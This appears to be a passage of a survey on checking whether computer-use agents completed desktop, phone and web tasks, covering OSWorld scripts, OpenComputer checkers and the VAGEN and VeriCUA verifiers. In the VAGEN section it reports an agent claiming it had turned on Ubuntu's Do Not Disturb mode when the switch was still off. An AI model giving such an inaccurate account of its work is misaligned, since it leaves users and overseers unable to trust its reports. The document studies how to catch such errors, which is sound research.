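A verifier can often inspect facts that the screenshots leave out, such as the contents of a saved file. One view is that a verifier that can read this hidden state regains most of the advantage that verifiers have with code. Researchers have built such verifiers as programs that read the software's state and as agents that explore the software after the agent being checked has finished.

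### A script for each task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes 369 desktop tasks, each with its own checking script. Each task starts from a prepared state in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. When the agent stops, the script retrieves the relevant files or settings and compares them with the expected result. *AndroidWorld* has similar checks for phone apps.

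In one OSWorld task, the agent must identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The script compares the new name with a short list that includes "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", so the agent can't pass by claiming it renamed the file. But *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports that one agent failed because it chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the list.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how much work reliable scripts take. The lab, which maintains the benchmark, spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release. AI companies and other users then reported about 300 problems, and about ten people spent two months fixing them. Many scripts had rejected valid solutions. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the script didn't allow for both ways of treating the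 blank line between them. Another task asked the agent to join two data files without specifying what to do with their header rows.

The scripts in the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, still reject some successful attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 of its tasks. The auditors found no errors among the roughly 202 attempts that the scripts accepted. Of the attempts that the scripts rejected, two annotators agreed that 34 had succeeded. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the scripts were sound on this sample but not complete, since they missed about 14 percent of roughly 236 successes. In one of the missed successes, the agent had changed Chrome's language to Korean by typing commands instead of using the menus.

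As of 7 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent. An agent framework that can also run code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, had reached 90.2 percent. In 2024, the best model completed 12 percent of the original OSWorld tasks, and people completed about 72 percent.

If the scripts still rejected 14 percent of correct results, a perfect agent would score only about 86 percent. The leading framework has scored higher than that, so the scripts must reject a smaller share of its correct results. The maintainers may have fixed more scripts, or newer agents may more often choose solutions the scripts accept. Script errors could still account for a good part of the remaining failures.

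### Checkers for whole applications

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) automates the writing of checks. For each of 33 desktop applications, an AI agent lists the kinds of state it can inspect and finds a reliable way to read each one, such as querying a browser through its debugging interface or reading a photo program's database. The agent turns these methods into about 18 commands per application and tests them on the real program with both right and wrong results.

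A language model then proposes realistic tasks without looking at the available commands, so that the benchmark isn't limited to tasks that are already easy to check. If a task needs a check that doesn't exist yet, the agent writes a new command for it, provided the application exposes the necessary state. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each.

These checks can catch errors that are nearly invisible on screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but typed both words into the first. In a screenshot, the text runs across the two cells and looks almost right. The checker reads each cell and finds the second one empty.

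The checkers also had many faults. Wei, Ma and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had a language model judge the results. The model and the checkers disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checkers were wrong on 76 of those, or 17 percent of all the tasks. In darktable, a photo program, an agent had correctly tagged three images, but the checker looked for the tags in the wrong database file and marked four of the ten criteria as failed. An automatic repair process, which could change the checker but not the task or the recorded result, fixed 68 of the 76.

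People also judged 120 finished attempts. The checkers agreed with the human judgments 85.2 percent of the time before the repairs and 94.1 percent afterwards. A language model that could search the screenshots for evidence agreed with them only 79 percent of the time. A weaker judge can therefore help debug a stronger checker, because their disagreements show where to look for mistakes. But comparing them can't reveal a mistake they both make.

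High agreement also doesn't show that the checks cover everything the task requires. The model and the checkers worked from the same list of criteria, so both could miss a requirement that wasn't on it. In one task, the agent must arrange a four-bar piano piece for piano and strings, with exact pitches for the viola and cello. The published examples of checks for this task count the parts, bars, notes and markings, but none compares the pitches. If there are no other checks, an arrangement with 52 wrong notes could pass, just as a wrong program can pass a test suite with too few inputs.

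In applications where saving matters, the test system also tries to save the agent's work before checking it. An agent that did not save could therefore pass, even though the user would lose the work.

### Sending a second agent to look

A person who doubts that a setting has changed doesn't write a script, but opens the settings page. VAGEN, the system that *Agentic Reward Modeling* describes, works similarly. A vision-language model receives the instruction, the final screenshot and a summary of the first agent's actions and observations. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and opinions, which may be wrong. The verifier then goes through up to three stages and stops as soon as the evidence is clear:

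1. It tries to decide from the summary and the final screenshot.
2. If they are inconclusive, it opens earlier screenshots.
3. If those don't settle the matter either, it inspects the software itself by running commands or clicking through the interface.

In one case, the user asked the agent to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opened the notification panel and tried to click the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. The switch was off in the screenshot before the click and didn't appear in any later one, so no one could be sure from the record whether the mode was on.

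VAGEN's verifier checked both screenshots and then the live desktop, where a notification was still showing. After first opening the wrong menu, it found the notification panel and saw that the switch was off. It confirmed this with system commands and marked the task as failed.

VAGEN's developers compared it with ProRe, an earlier system that also inspects the software. In ProRe, one model decides what to look for and a second agent carries out the inspection. According to VAGEN's developers, the first model has no direct access to the recording or the software, so it can request inspections that make no sense. They also tested several judges of recorded trajectories. All the systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and assessed its attempts at the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks:

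| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge of recorded trajectories | 84.7% | 78.1% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 83.1% |

VAGEN's agreement is almost ten points lower in the last column mainly because the scripts rejected 34 successful attempts. Those successes make up 9.4 percent of all attempts, so VAGEN must have accepted nearly all 34. A researcher with only the scripts would conclude that VAGEN was wrong about one attempt in six, rather than the one in fourteen measured against the human labels. The scripts are too inaccurate to measure a verifier this good.

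The human labels are not fully independent of the scripts, because the script's result determined the label whenever the two annotators disagreed, which happened on only four attempts.

VAGEN's advantage was also clear with UI-TARS, a weaker agent that usually failed. VAGEN was right about 88.5 percent of the attempts it accepted, compared with at most 76.6 percent for the judges of recorded trajectories.

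VAGEN's agreement with the scripts fell from 83.1 to 78.5 percent when all its tools for inspecting the live software were removed. It fell to 79.4 percent when the verifier could run commands but not click, and only to 82.0 percent when it could click but not run commands. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the programs as a person would. Reading files and settings directly added little, though OpenComputer's results suggest that it can add much more when someone has worked out in advance where to look.

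*Agentic Reward Modeling* also argues that these tasks are easier to verify than to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9 percent of them in an average of 28.5 steps, but verified 83.1 percent correctly in 17.4 steps. The reduction in steps is real, but the percentages aren't a fair comparison, because a verifier that always answered "success" would agree with the scripts on 55.9 percent of the attempts, whereas an agent can't complete a task by guessing between two answers.

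The developers also trained UI-TARS on about 6,000 generated tasks, using VAGEN's verdicts as rewards. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4 percent to 34.3 percent with VAGEN and to 30.5 percent with ProRe. Every other judge they tried also improved the agent. These scores came from the scripts, so the agent's true success rates were probably somewhat higher.

### Learning what to check

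VAGEN relies on written instructions and a capable general model. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriCUA* that a verifier has to learn from experience which checks are worth making. If a task requires notes on every slide, for example, one slide without notes is enough to show that it failed. GPT-5.4, working from instructions alone, asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained verifier in *VeriCUA* asked for a slide with missing notes and stopped once it had found one.

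In VeriCUA, a model called the judge writes a list of criteria and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can then send the unresolved ones to the probe, a separate GUI agent that inspects the live software for up to two rounds of 15 steps. Training changes only the judge.

The training reward depends on whether the verdict matches the benchmark's script and whether the judge used the probe. A correct verdict earns 1.0 without the probe and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict costs 0.7 without the probe and 0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict costs 1.0. If the judge would be right with probability p from the record alone and with probability q after probing, its expected rewards are

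without probing: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

with probing: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

If probing would make the judge right 90 percent of the time, probing is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.76. The judge therefore has an incentive to probe doubtful cases and decide clear ones at once.

### Why each final state allows only one attempt

GRPO's comparison of several attempts at one problem works for an agent learning to do tasks, because the developer can restore the starting state as often as needed. A verifier starts from whatever state the agent left behind, and Wang, Lu and colleagues give three reasons why it gets only one attempt at each:

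- Repeating the agent's actions may lead to a different state. A program might load more slowly the second time, for instance, so that a click misses its target.
- Two identical screens can hide different states, such as a saved document and an unsaved one. The developer therefore can't confirm from screenshots that a replay worked.
- Probing changes the state. If the probe switches to another sheet or closes a dialog, the next attempt starts from somewhere else.

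The judge therefore makes one attempt at each final state. Training adjusts each reward much as GRPO does, but uses the average and standard deviation of a batch of different states. A verdict can then score above average just because the state was easy to judge. This adds noise to training, though it should even out over many states.

The constraint is partly practical. A snapshot of the virtual machine can restore a final state, but VAGEN's developers point out that making and loading snapshots takes considerable time and storage. To get several verdicts on one state, they instead told the verifier to read without changing anything and ran the checks one after another. Taking the majority verdict improved accuracy. Even without the read-only instruction, the verifier rarely altered important evidence.

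### What training the verifier achieved

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested VeriCUA on tasks from OSWorld, MobileWorld (phones) and WebArena-Verified (websites), after training it only on OSWorld:

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1 billion parameters | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| Untrained, 4 billion parameters | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Kimi K2.6, untrained | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
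| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

The untrained judges with at least 4 billion parameters all averaged between 68 and 70 percent, and Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than scale. The results by platform only partly support this. On desktop tasks, the larger untrained judges did better, and GPT-5.4 came within 0.1 points of the trained model, but it did badly on phones and websites, which lowered its average. Training made a small model competitive with a much larger one, which is useful when every training attempt must be judged.

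On desktop tasks, the trained judge scored 74.1 percent without the probe and 82.0 percent with up to two rounds of probing. The probe also works better when the judge's request specifies where to look. To check whether an agent had turned off a presentation setting, the trained judge directed the probe to the program's options menu, and the probe needed two steps. When another judge named only the setting, the probe searched for nine steps without finding it.

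Training with VeriCUA's rewards also improved an agent slightly. The share of 280 tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9 to 47.1 percent, a gain of about nine tasks. Rewards from the untrained judge produced about half that gain. The trained judge tried to use the probe in only 4.3 percent of its decisions during this training, so nearly all its rewards came from reading the recorded actions and screenshots. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that inspecting hidden state improves training.

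### Why the two sets of results can't be compared

VAGEN's 92.9 percent looks much better than VeriCUA's 74.1, but the tests had little in common:

| | VAGEN | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 361 desktop attempts by one agent | 414 desktop, 100 phone and 100 web attempts by five agents |
| Labels | People's corrections to the scripts | Uncorrected scripts |
| Selection | All 361 tasks | Only attempts with the same outcome in six replays |
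| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A 4-billion-parameter judge with a larger probe |

VeriCUA's desktop score of 82.0 percent is close to VAGEN's 83.1 percent agreement with scripts, but the two figures come from different attempts. The selection for VeriCUA also left out attempts that ended differently when replayed, and those attempts may be harder or easier to judge than the rest.

Wang, Lu and colleagues also ran VAGEN on their own attempts, using the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and it scored 65.3 percent on desktop tasks. This suggests that VAGEN's method needs a stronger model, but it doesn't show which system would be better if both used the same strong model.

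The labels also affect what VeriCUA learns. If a script wrongly rejects "Mount Huashan.jpg", training rewards the judge for rejecting it too. The uncorrected scripts can't reveal the problem, because they count the judge's mistake as correct.

### How this compares with checking code

A program is easy to reset, but a desktop task needs a whole virtual machine with the right applications open. One OSWorld task refers to the position of the user's cursor in a document, so the setup has to open the document and press the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the task starts in the wrong state. XLANG Lab cut a full benchmark run from more than ten hours to minutes by running up to 50 machines at once in the cloud. Resetting the starting state is therefore mostly a matter of money, but restoring the final state is still harder.

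Verdicts on small programs are also easy to repeat. Results for GUI agents are harder to repeat because timing affects them, and XLANG Lab found that scores could depend on the speed of the computer running the test. A saved file is an exception, since a verifier with a copy can check it repeatedly, much as it would check a function's output.

Access to a program's state varies. A function returns its result directly, and many desktop programs keep theirs in files and databases that a checker can read. Phones give a checker less access. On AndroidWorld, VAGEN couldn't run commands or code and had to click through the apps, but its verdicts still matched the benchmark's on 93.1 percent of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. AndroidWorld's tasks are relatively simple, so this result doesn't show that access is unimportant.

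The effort of writing the checker is the smallest difference between screen tasks and code, since good tests for code also take work. OSWorld's initial review took more than an hour per task, and months of repairs followed, whereas OpenComputer's pipeline writes its checkers automatically. But someone has to keep a GUI checker up to date with the application. When darktable's database layout didn't match the checker's assumptions, the checker failed the agent's correct work.

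Reading hidden state therefore recovers much of the advantage for desktop software on a machine the developer controls. OpenComputer's checkers matched human judgments on 94 percent of attempts, in the same range as good test suites for code. The evidence is weaker for phones and weakest for the web, where VeriCUA's average agreement was 63 percent.

### Live websites and results with no fixed standard

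A live website can change at any time, and its most important state is on a server that the verifier can't read. XLANG Lab describes shopping sites that blocked agents as bots, a car-rental site that added tests to keep out bots, and a speed-testing site that removed the export feature one task depended on. Booking tasks also become impossible once their dates have passed. The maintainers updated the scripts, routed traffic through other addresses and replaced some sites with similar ones, but these fixes last only until the sites change again.

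Developers can avoid this by building copies of websites. *OSWorld 2.0*, a harder successor released in June 2026, uses mock websites, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). The developer controls the server, so a script can read the orders the server has received and reset them afterwards. But success on a copy doesn't show that the agent can handle the real site, and the copy's checker can't confirm whether a user's real order went through.

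A second agent could check a purchase by opening the order page in the user's account. In one of VAGEN's own examples, buying a book takes many steps, but checking the order takes only a few. Because the verifier has access to a real account, however, its mistakes could do harm. VAGEN recommends isolated environments with limited permissions, and rules that let the verifier read but not change anything. Those protections are easier to provide on a test machine than on a user's shopping account.

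Some results are visible on the screen but hard for a program to judge. Wei, Ma and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from OpenComputer because their scripts couldn't reliably check at least one criterion. In a diagram, for example, a script can find two boxes and an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect them. The number is small partly because the system had already filtered out tasks that were hard to check, so it doesn't show how rare such tasks are in ordinary work.

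Longer tasks make it harder to rely on scripts alone. *OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. The benchmark scores them by many weighted checkpoints, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that model judges decide 11.5 percent of the score. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiments, the same model served as both agent and evaluator, so both could miss the same errors.

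Access to the software also can't supply a standard that the request leaves out. If a user asks for a purple background, a script can read the exact colour, but someone still has to decide which shades count as purple. The problem is greater for a condolence email. A script can confirm that it went to the right address, and a second agent can read every word, but neither check shows whether the email is good.
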